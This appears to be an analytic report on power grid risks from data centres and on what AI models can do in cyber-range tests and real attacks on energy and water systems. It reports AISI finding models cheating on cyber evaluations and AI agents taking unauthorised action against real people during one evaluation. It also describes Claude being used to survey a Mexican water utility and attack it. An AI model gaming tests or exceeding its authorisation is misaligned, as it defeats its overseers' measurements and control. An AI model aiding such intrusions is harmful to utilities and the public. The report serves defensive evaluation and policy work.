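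The longer-term outlook is worse, and data centres are a bigger part of it. Robb (2026), NERC's chief executive, told Congress in March that 13 of the 23 areas could struggle to meet demand over the next decade. The reserve margin, the amount by which supply exceeds expected peak demand, is shrinking. According to Kearney and McLaughlin, in *U.S. faces growing risks of power outages due to rising winter demand*, NERC expects it to fall from nearly 30 per cent to about 14 per cent by 2030 in PJM, the largest regional grid in North America, and from 11 to 4 per cent in MISO, the Midwestern grid. Kearney and McLaughlin also attribute part of the winter problem to electric heating and the growth of solar power, which produces most in summer.

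Power station closures are a large part of the problem too. According to Energy Musings' *Fern Highlights Long-Term Grid Risks Noted By NERC* (2026), NERC's assessment from the previous year projected 78 GW of closures over ten years, or 115 GW including plants whose owners had not yet begun the formal process. If data centres and the digital economy cause more than half of the 224 GW growth in the summer peak, they add more than 112 GW, which is close to the higher estimate of closures. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different years, but it suggests that both causes are significant.

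New York shows why a shortage cannot be divided neatly between its causes. *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033* (Walton, 2026) reports that the state's grid operator expects to be about 225 MW short in 2033 and 1,850 MW short by 2036. *New York Needs to Stop Closing Dependable Power Plants* (Caiazza) lists the operator's assumptions, which include 1,700 MW of data centres, 1,000 MW of new industry and 1,471 MW of plant closures. Most of the 2036 shortage would disappear without the data centres, but most of it would also disappear if they were built and the plants stayed open. Caiazza opposes the closures and emphasises their role, but an opponent of data centres could use the same figures to blame the data centres. The age of New York's power stations and the limited help available from neighbouring states also contribute.

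### When data centres leave the grid together

Data centres can threaten a grid even when it has plenty of power, because sudden drops in demand also upset the balance between generation and consumption. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the first large case, in Virginia on 10 July 2024.

1. At about 19:00, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Relays disconnected the line in 42 milliseconds.
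2. Many short circuits disappear once a line is off, so automatic equipment at both ends switched it back on to check. The fault was permanent, and repeated attempts caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Relays cleared each one correctly.
3. Each short circuit cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal for a fraction of a second. Data centres switched to their backup supplies to protect their computers.
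4. Some backup systems return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Others count the dips, and if there are typically three within a minute, they stay on backup until someone reconnects them by hand. The first three dips came within 16 seconds.
5. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid, and it did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres.

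Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to return to normal. Voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal because the lines were carrying less power, so operators switched off equipment that normally keeps voltage up. NERC concluded that neither change had reached a dangerous level. However, planners have traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, and nobody had expected to lose so much demand at once.

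Frequency may be less of a concern than voltage. The eastern North American grid is so large that losing 3,000 MW of demand would raise its frequency by only about 0.1 hertz, assuming the rise is proportional to the loss. The same loss would raise frequency more on a smaller grid. Voltage is a local problem, and many data centres are close together. Excessive voltage also contributed to the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

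A loss of that size has since occurred. On 22 July 2026, a line fault in Ashburn, Virginia, led data centres using more than 3 GW, about 3 per cent of PJM's demand at the time, to switch to backup power, according to POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. PJM reported no effect on the reliability of the main grid. Henry's *Large Load Risk* describes a rapid frequency spike. Shalin Savalia, who wrote the POWER article and designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, argues that companies have copied designs from site to site, so their equipment reacts in the same way at the same time. In his view, no individual setting was wrong, but nobody had coordinated the data centres' settings with the way utilities switch lines back on.

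### What NERC has required since

NERC's standards apply to companies registered with it, such as grid operators and owners of power lines, but it does not yet have a registration category for data centres. In September 2025 it issued recommendations about large loads, according to ScottMadden, a consultancy. The replies showed that registered companies generally lacked adequate ways to manage the risks. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, which was only the third in its history according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*.

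The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven "Essential Actions". Grid companies should collect data on each data centre's backup-power settings, work out how much demand could disappear at once, and change the system so that ordinary faults do not cause such losses. They should also test new sites, where possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10 per cent, install fault recorders and set up direct communication with data-centre staff. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but the actions were not mandatory, and NERC could not penalise them for ignoring the actions.

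On 16 July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, ordered it to file the first mandatory standards for computational loads by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) explains that voluntary deadlines could not give the certainty the problem required. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC's plan includes three standards. NERC also proposes to register data centres directly, with a draft threshold of 20 MW, which would include many sites far smaller than the giant AI campuses. The standards will not be binding until FERC approves them.

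Texas has moved faster, and its rules on "ride-through", the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance, took effect on 1 August. Savalia warns that some existing data centres cannot meet such requirements without new equipment or design changes that could take years, so the risk will probably remain after the first standards take effect.

### Power swings from AI training

A data centre that trains AI can also disturb the grid when there is no fault. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then exchange results, and many of them use less power while they wait. Their power use therefore rises and falls together, sometimes every few seconds, and it can drop sharply if the run pauses to save its progress or crashes. Power use in an ordinary data centre changes fairly smoothly because it serves many customers whose demands rise and fall at different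 times.

If a 500 MW site's demand varies by 40 per cent during each cycle, the grid has to absorb a 200 MW swing repeatedly. Governors and control-centre software may respond too slowly to smooth out the swings, which can grow if their frequency matches one at which the grid naturally oscillates. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports "significant oscillations that occur in seconds", which leave operators little or no time to respond. The warning covers cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres as well as AI training.

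The computing itself causes these swings, so better ride-through settings would not solve the problem. Data centres can smooth the swings with batteries, or with software that changes the chips' power use more gradually. In its May alert, NERC asks grid companies to find out what each site is for and how fast its demand can change, and to review a site again if its use changes, for example from a cryptocurrency mine to an AI training centre. However, it asks for the rate in megawatts per minute, which describes slow changes better than swings that reverse every few seconds.

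### Whether these risks belong with cyber risk

Shortages of power make an attack more damaging even if the attacker gains no new skill. Suppose a region has a peak demand of 100 GW and a reserve margin of 30 per cent. On a very cold evening, frozen equipment and fuel shortages disable 12 GW of power stations, leaving 18 GW to spare. An attacker who disconnects another 3 GW causes no shortage. With a margin of 14 per cent, the region has only 2 GW to spare, and the same attack leaves it 1 GW short. A large reserve margin is less useful against a cascading failure that takes minutes, because power stations that aren't running cannot start in time, but it still helps operators restore power afterwards.

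Operators can also reduce the grid's margins if they rely on AI tools to raise line limits or hold fewer reserves. Data centres give attackers another way to disturb the grid. Zografopoulos and colleagues include attacks that alter demand among the threats to modern power systems. If equipment from a few suppliers controls the backup power at hundreds of sites, an attacker who compromised that equipment might deliberately cause an event like the accidental one in Virginia.

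The argument against grouping these risks is that their remedies have little in common. Shortages require power stations, lines, batteries or limits on new connections, none of which would fix vulnerable software or a corrupted manual. Simultaneous disconnections require better settings. Grid planners dealt with growing demand long before AI, and a regulator who treated all of these risks as an AI security problem might give money and authority to the wrong people. But the risks do interact, so even if separate teams make the repairs, planners should test them together, for example by simulating a cyberattack during a cold spell with several gas plants out of service.

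### Data centres that reduce demand when asked

Supporters reply that data centres could make the grid more secure. Utilities build enough capacity for the busiest hours of the year, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. A data centre that cut its demand in the busiest hours could use this spare capacity without requiring many new power stations. It could do this by delaying a training run, moving work to another region or running on its own generators. CSIS cites an estimate by Norris and co-authors that up to 100 GW of flexible data centres could connect to the US grid with minimal new generation. That is more than the 84 GW CSIS expects by 2030. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, is testing the idea at three sites.

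AI may also save energy elsewhere. According to CSIS, the IEA estimates that AI could save the United States nearly 2,500 petajoules by 2035, about 4.5 per cent of demand in the three most energy-intensive sectors. Spread evenly over a year, that is about 79 GW, close to CSIS's forecast for data centres. However, the estimate depends on companies adopting every available application, and much of the saving would presumably be in fuel rather than electricity, so it would not relieve congested power lines.

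Flexibility is already part of emergency planning. Skinner reports that this winter, grid operators in areas with large loads can ask the Department of Energy for authority to order those loads onto backup generators as a last resort. But this may not be enough in a long shortage. According to Caiazza's summary of the grid operator's findings, New York City could be about 1,850 MW short for 15 consecutive hours on a summer day by 2036. The batteries that protect data centres from voltage dips are not meant to last that long, so the sites would need generators with plenty of fuel or would have to stop working. Owners lose money when their expensive AI chips are idle, so contracts would have to make stopping worthwhile.

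Data centres must also be able to stay connected before grid operators will trust them to disconnect on request. Savalia argues that the same equipment, settings and tests determine both abilities, and that the industry can hardly sell flexibility to a grid operator that has just lost 3 GW of demand without warning. Flexible data centres will need a way to receive instructions, and NERC's alert suggests phone calls or the SCADA systems that already control substations. A system that can remove several gigawatts of demand in an emergency would be an attractive target for attackers, so it will need at least as much protection as the controls of a large power station.

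## What AI models can do in tests against company networks and industrial controls

How much AI models can do by themselves is the first point of disagreement between people who expect widespread disruption and people who doubt that anyone could black out half a country. Researchers can partly test this on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without hurting anyone. Results for ordinary company networks changed a great deal during 2026, while those for the industrial equipment that runs a grid are scarcer and harder to interpret.

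### Company networks

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI placed weaknesses in the network so that there is always a route through it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

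No model finished the course until April 2026, when Anthropic's model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close together. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would finish three times or fewer in about a quarter of sets of ten attempts, and six times or more in another quarter.

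AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Despite its name, it simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, not an energy company. Its defences include a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection against malicious software. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reported that AISI did not deliberately build in a route through the range, and that the NCSC reviewed the design without finding a complete one. To succeed, a model had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research part of the network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would manage this.

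| Zero Energy, published December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These results are much less likely to be luck than the earlier ones, because a model with a true success rate below about 78 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

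In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score of any model on The Last Ones and nearly completed it, yet it never solved Zero Energy. Following a trail of planted weaknesses is evidently a different skill from finding a way through a network that had no weaknesses its builders knew of. Help Net Security reported that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

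### How much Zero Energy proves

The most important caveat is that AISI misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal servers they should have had to break in to reach, although they still had no passwords. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the models therefore started from "a position of assumed compromise". The test provides little evidence about how an outsider would get in, and is more relevant to intruders who already have a foothold, as Volt Typhoon has had for years in American infrastructure.

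The models also ran without the safeguards of the public versions, and no security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had disabled a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. It had also installed no security updates from September 2026 or later.

Other differences could make real companies easier targets. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old machines that large organisations accumulate. Haigh, of the NCSC, said it may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. AISI did not measure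 uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with a model than without it.

A model's performance also depends on the software around it. Booz Allen ranked 18 models on an attack against a company network, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th. When Booz Allen ran the same model with software that links it to hacking tools and keeps it on task, it rivalled Mythos and closed a gap of 67 points, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. A low score for a model tested without such software is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

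High scores can also mislead. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches its goal through a flaw in the test gets credit for a skill it may not have. The router error in Zero Energy was broadly this kind of flaw, though the models still had a lot of work to do after getting past it.

### Flaws in real software

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, uses current software and devices in its FrontierCyber test. The targets include databases, phones and routers, according to *FrontierCyber*. Irregular does not plant flaws in them, so a model may need to discover a zero-day, a flaw that has no patch because those who could fix it don't know about it. In other cases, the model can exploit a known flaw in a realistic setting. Each challenge has a goal that the testers can verify.

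Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, on work done with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that let it run its own commands on the server. It also found one in a common web browser, but Irregular had turned off a protective layer of the browser, so a real attack would have needed a second flaw to get past that layer.

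The difficulty labels are only predictions. GPT-6 Astra solved more of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better as the predicted difficulty rose from Easy to Hard. The Elite result is clearer. Irregular concluded that the model's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets", but AISI described as "hardened" a network that the same model broke into in every run it finished. A utility's description of its systems as hardened is therefore very little evidence that they would withstand this model.

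Irregular also ran ten long attack scenarios that required the model to plan and recover from mistakes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts, up from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. On shorter tasks, the newer model hardly improved in only one area, evasion, which is the skill an intruder in a monitored utility would need most. It scored 52 per cent, against 51 for the older model. This is thin evidence, because the set of shorter tasks has only 22 challenges in total.

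### How fast the ability is growing

AISI measures growth in capability with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The model may finish such a task in two minutes, and it may fail at some tasks that take an expert five minutes and succeed at some that take an hour.

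In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model moved that figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. METR's results for software engineering, a related but broader skill, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

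Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, or nearly two years at the February rate, but Mythos Preview appeared little more than six months after Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time, but that could explain only part of the difference.

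AISI could not give a precise horizon for either model because its tasks had become too easy. In May it did not know whether the two models marked a faster trend or an isolated jump. In December it said it had no evidence that the acceleration would slow, which is a weaker claim than a forecast that it will continue.

The token limit makes results comparable over time but understates what a well-funded attacker could do. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that performance rose by about the same amount each time the computing budget grew by a given factor, and it found no point at which extra computing stopped helping. An attacker can therefore buy some improvement without waiting for a better model.

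None of these rates measures how quickly models are getting better at causing blackouts. AISI's narrow tasks test skills such as breaking into websites and working out how a program functions. Experts timed only a little over a third of the tasks, and AISI relied on expert estimates for the rest. A utility can reasonably use the trend to judge how soon its office network will face better attackers, but it needs other evidence about its substations.

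### Industrial controls

AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April 2026, but it got stuck in the office IT systems, so the test did not measure its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May a later version got through both the IT systems and the controls without human help in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had completed the range. The range had no defenders, and the model was given access at the start. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

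*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested models on the equipment of a digital substation, where relays and other devices exchange measurements and commands over a network. Of its 81 tasks, 30 involve reading configuration files, 30 involve analysing recorded network traffic, and 21 are live tasks on a simulated device, such as opening a breaker or changing the setting of a protective relay. For many of the live tasks, a separate program checks whether the device changed, so a model cannot pass just by reporting success.

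Keppler and colleagues ran the live tasks in two ways. In one, the model worked mostly through an ordinary command line. In the other, it also had tools that turn the substation's protocols into simple functions.

| Model | Live tasks without special tools | Live tasks with special tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
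| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |

The models tested could already use the vocabulary of substations, but without the tools they had difficulty sending correctly formed messages and keeping track of the results. The open-weight models MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3.5 gained most from the tools. The need for industrial knowledge may therefore be a weaker protection for the grid, because one skilled person can write such tools and many others can then use them. All the models tested are much older than GPT-6 Astra.

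GPT-5.1's score of 98.1 per cent needs careful interpretation because some tasks give partial credit. It is also hard to reconcile with Keppler and colleagues' statement that models had low success on the most harmful tasks, such as disabling a protective function. The tasks are also short. GPT-5.1's median run took 25 seconds and 17,400 tokens, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 4,200 times as many. The live tasks specify which device to attack and what to do to it. Someone attacking a real utility would have to work out both, and commercial devices may behave differently from the simulated one.

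### Plans and executed attacks

In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a study of how well ten models could plan attacks on power grids and water systems. Frenos told each model the target, the access already available, the possible actions and the goal. The model had to put the actions in an order that would work, and Frenos checked the plan in a simulation, so the scores are for plans rather than executed attacks. The 16,980 tests included 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulator runs, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

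Frenos tested six frontier models, according to the fuller breakdown in Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*. Three of them succeeded in 92.9, 91.9 and 89.5 per cent of attempts, and the other three in 31.9, 18.8 and 17.9 per cent. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2 per cent and the best American one 5.2 per cent. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) described only the three lower-scoring models as frontier models, which wrongly implied that less advanced models had beaten them.

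Surprisingly, an open-weight model beat half of the frontier models. Some frontier models may have refused to plan attacks, in which case their low scores would reflect safeguards more than ability. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check this.

A score near 90 per cent shows that the best models can reason about an industrial attack when someone has already collected the facts. Frenos found that, even with those facts, models sometimes left out necessary steps or assumed access they did not have. A planner can correct such mistakes on paper, but making them in a real control network may alert someone to the intrusion.

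*Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes Booz Allen's tests of AI models on physical equipment in its Virginia laboratory. The testbed imitates a factory, with hundreds of IT and operational technology (OT) devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The operators told the models which ranges of network addresses to work in but gave them no engineering documents. The models met all eight objectives, and in the last test one took control of the arm and moved it. In one run, a model went from the edge of the network to acting within the control systems in just over 16 minutes. A person had to approve each action before it could affect physical equipment.

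The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own commands, as a skilled engineer might, which makes the result more worrying for utilities whose older equipment accepts forged commands. Firewalls and other protections slowed the models or flagged their activity. One controller at first refused an instruction to stop, and in one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often found a way around such barriers. The moving arm is hard to dismiss, but the "all eight" result is less impressive than it would be from an independent tester, because Booz Allen chose the objectives and sells protection against such attacks.

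In a test, researchers at the security company Forescout successfully used Claude to adapt an attack from one programmable logic controller (PLC) to another model by the same manufacturer. But Cybersecurity Dive reported that significant hurdles remained before anyone could repeat the attack without human guidance. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) reports that the work also destroyed hardware by accident.

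### What carries over to a grid

The results on company networks apply fairly directly to a utility's office network. An attacker who only wants to lock up billing records, or to frighten a company into shutting down as Colonial Pipeline did, may not need to break into the industrial controls.

An attacker who wants to cause a blackout also needs process knowledge, which means knowing what the equipment does and which changes would cause harm. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that people take years to acquire this knowledge and that attackers have rarely had the time. CritBench and the Booz Allen test suggest that models already have much of the general knowledge, but models lack details of the specific grid they would be attacking. In the earlier example of a city with three lines, opening line C would achieve nothing, while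 opening line A would start a cascade only if the operators were breaking the N-1 rule. To choose the right line, a model would have to know how much power each one was carrying that evening.

A utility has that information in its control room and engineering files, and an agent that has broken into the office network could read thousands of documents to find it. The Frenos results suggest that the best models could then turn it into a plausible plan. The knowledge barrier therefore protects a utility less if it keeps its network diagrams and relay settings on ordinary office servers.

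Differences between sites are a stronger barrier. Each substation may contain equipment of several ages and makes, with settings that suit local conditions. In Forescout's research, moving an attack between two PLCs from the same manufacturer required human help. An attacker also can't practise on a utility's equipment without risking discovery. These difficulties multiply when an attack must hit many sites at once, which is why GovAI considers operational capacity the main limit on a catastrophic attack.

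Even a failed attack may interrupt service, Infobae notes, because industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic. An unreliable agent is poorly suited to causing a coordinated blackout, but it could easily stop a pump or a generator accidentally.

Physical safety devices limit what any command can do. A mechanical device that stops a turbine when it spins too fast works without a network, so nobody can switch it off remotely. Protective relays are more exposed because modern ones are computers. In the Booz Allen laboratory, a model recognised a relay as critical to safety and worked out how it might interfere with the relay's communications. Damaging a transformer while several layers of protection are working would take more than that. None of these tests measured whether a model could damage live grid equipment.

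Most of the results come from tests without live defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours to solve Zero Energy, long enough for an alert security team to disconnect the affected machines. A small utility with nobody on duty overnight might not notice until morning. The 16-minute run in Virginia would have left even a well-staffed team little time to respond. Haigh expects attacks like those on Zero Energy to be detectable but warns that detection helps only if defenders react in time, Diario TI reported.

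Defenders can use such tests as well. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, much faster than they could have without it. Rehearsing attacks on real control equipment is much riskier, as the damage in the Forescout laboratory shows.

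### The test that would settle most

In the most informative test, a model would try to get from a utility's office network to its breakers while people defended the system. The test would use real relays and controllers connected to a program that calculates power flows and frequency, to show whether opening the breakers the model chose would cause a simulated blackout. Keppler and colleagues plan to move some of their tasks onto physical hardware, which would be a first step toward such a test.

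The models should start outside the network and face several sites that different engineers have set up. AISI plans to test starts from both outside and inside the network in the next version of Zero Energy. Security staff should be free to disconnect machines, and grid operators to restore power by hand. The test should measure how much demand lost power and for how long, because obtaining an administrator's password doesn't show either. Skilled attackers should also try the same test without AI and then with it, so that researchers can measure how much AI helps them.

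If the models reached the breakers but operators restored power within an hour, the sceptics would have good evidence that recovery protects the grid even when its cyber defences fail. Outages lasting days at several sites would be strong evidence against their view. If the models repeatedly failed to get past the buffer zone between office and control systems, that would suggest utilities should spend their money there first.

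Such a test would be expensive because twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time would take about 185 hours, with a security team and grid operators on duty throughout. It would also need very strict isolation. AISI later disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

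If researchers can make only one improvement to the existing ranges, they should add live defenders. Models can already break into networks and move industrial equipment in tests where nobody intervenes. Their evasion scores have hardly changed, and a gain of a few points in those scores could matter more to a well-run utility than another doubling of the time horizon.

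## What attackers have done with AI to energy and water systems

AI has so far looked less dangerous in real attacks, where people with a motive target working equipment, than in cyber-range tests, which measure what a model can do when nobody intervenes. It helps to ask whether each incident had a physical effect, such as an open breaker or a stopped pump, and whether investigators have established that AI played a part, only suspect it, or have found no sign of it. News coverage often blurs the answers, so that one attack that used AI and another that did damage are treated together as evidence that AI attacks do damage. None of the best-documented cases up to early December 2026 clearly involved both AI and a physical effect.

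### Attacks on power systems before AI

The December 2015 attack on three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies took about 19 months to prepare and cut power for up to six hours. The attackers stole passwords, studied the companies' control software and used it to open breakers at one substation after another. They also sabotaged the devices staff used to control the breakers remotely, so crews had to drive out and close them by hand.

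The Industroyer malware cut power in Kyiv for an hour in 2016. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had intended to do more. They had included a component to disable protective relays, apparently so that equipment would be damaged when operators restored the power, but errors in the code stopped it from working. The attackers were state-backed and had long experience of Ukrainian networks, yet they managed only the easier part of their plan, cutting the power.

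Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, has stayed in American networks for long periods. It mostly uses stolen accounts and the administration tools already on victims' computers, which makes its activity hard to distinguish from that of staff. It spent more than 300 days inside a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. Its intrusions have had no known physical effect. Much of its access predates capable AI models, which shows that a skilled state could already break into these networks and stay there without them.

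On 29 December 2025, attackers hit more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. According to CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, they entered the farms through internet-facing devices that didn't require multi-factor authentication, and some controllers still had default passwords. They damaged controllers and cut the farms' communications with the grid operator, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the heat plant, where the intruders had spent months, security software blocked their wiper, a program meant to destroy data on the plant's computers. CERT Polska suspected that a language model had helped write a different wiper, which the attackers used against a manufacturing company the same day.

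Researchers linked the Polish attack to Russia but disagreed about which group was responsible. At the farms, the attackers needed little skill to reach many sites at once, because they came in through exposed devices with weak login checks. To interrupt supply, they would have needed more knowledge of each site, or more time, than they evidently had.

### The water utility in Monterrey

The best evidence of AI in an attack on a utility comes from Mexico. In late February 2026 researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of files from an unknown attacker who had been stealing data from Mexican government organisations since December. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the part of the campaign aimed at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos examined more than 350 of the files, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written, so AI's role is well established.

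The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running software that passes data between office systems and industrial equipment. Without being told to look for such a server, it identified this one as something that might lead to the water system and rated it a valuable target. It then read the vendor's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had breached the controls. OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish.

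AI mainly saved the attacker time. Claude wrote a 17,000-line toolkit with 49 modules, all based on publicly known techniques, and revised it whenever something failed. Within two days, it turned a basic program for controlling infected machines into a professional one. Dragos thinks this kind of work would normally take days or weeks. Claude also supplied a little expertise, because the attacker had shown no interest in industrial systems or real knowledge of them until Claude pointed one out.

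A single password, which the utility had changed from the default, stopped the attempt. With the default password, the attacker would have gained access to a platform that can monitor and control industrial equipment. They would still have had to work out what to change, and the files contain no evidence of whether Claude could have told them.

Dragos concluded that current models give attackers no new industrial capability. The company sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in advising that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough. It has no such interest in concluding that AI's abilities are limited, which makes that conclusion easier to believe. However, the attack took place before the release of Mythos Preview and the two Astra models, so the conclusion may not apply to those models.

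### Scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026 the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency issued a joint advisory, AA26-231A, titled *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. It warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts that target a family of programmable logic controllers (PLCs) common in American industry. Energy and water were among the most targeted sectors. The scripts pass for ordinary monitoring tools and can read or change a controller's memory and program. The attackers look for controllers exposed to the internet, then exploit known flaws and default or weak passwords.

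The five agencies reported no outage or damage. They assessed that the attackers were testing scripts on particular models and learning about sites so that they could disrupt those sites later. They said AI "dramatically" reduced the expertise and time needed to write such scripts. The advisory's main text does not explain how the agencies knew that AI had written the scripts, or how long the work would have taken without it. Five agencies are unlikely to have invented the claim, but outsiders can't check it the way Dragos could check the files from Mexico.

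The advisory also did not name an attacker, as *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) pointed out. The article quoted Brian Proctor, chief executive of Frenos, the company that tested how well models plan attacks on infrastructure. Proctor called the activity "the first half of an effects operation" and expected the second half to take little effort. That is plausible for a small waterworks, where stopping any pump may be enough, but less so for a grid, where the attacker has to find a combination of losses that the N-1 rule does not cover.

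The attackers were still preparing, so defences had not yet had to stop them. Taking a controller off the internet would block this route whether a person or an AI wrote the script. Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, similarly argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) that basic security controls mattered more than better detection of AI. But some owners don't know their controllers are online, because an outside contractor set up the connection.

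### Refrigerators and small hydro plants

In the most destructive case that people have linked to AI, attackers changed the defrost settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarket sites on the night of 11 October 2026. Food spoiled and at least 15 fires broke out, according to *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026) by the Centre de Coordination des Crises Cyber (C4). C4 brings together France's cyber security agency, intelligence services and military. One supermarket owner estimated the national cost at tens of millions of euros, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*.

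The attackers also hit equipment at several small French hydroelectric plants at the same time. C4 described the effects there as moderate and gave no figure for lost output. The plants received far less attention than the fires, although they were the part of the attack that involved the energy supply.

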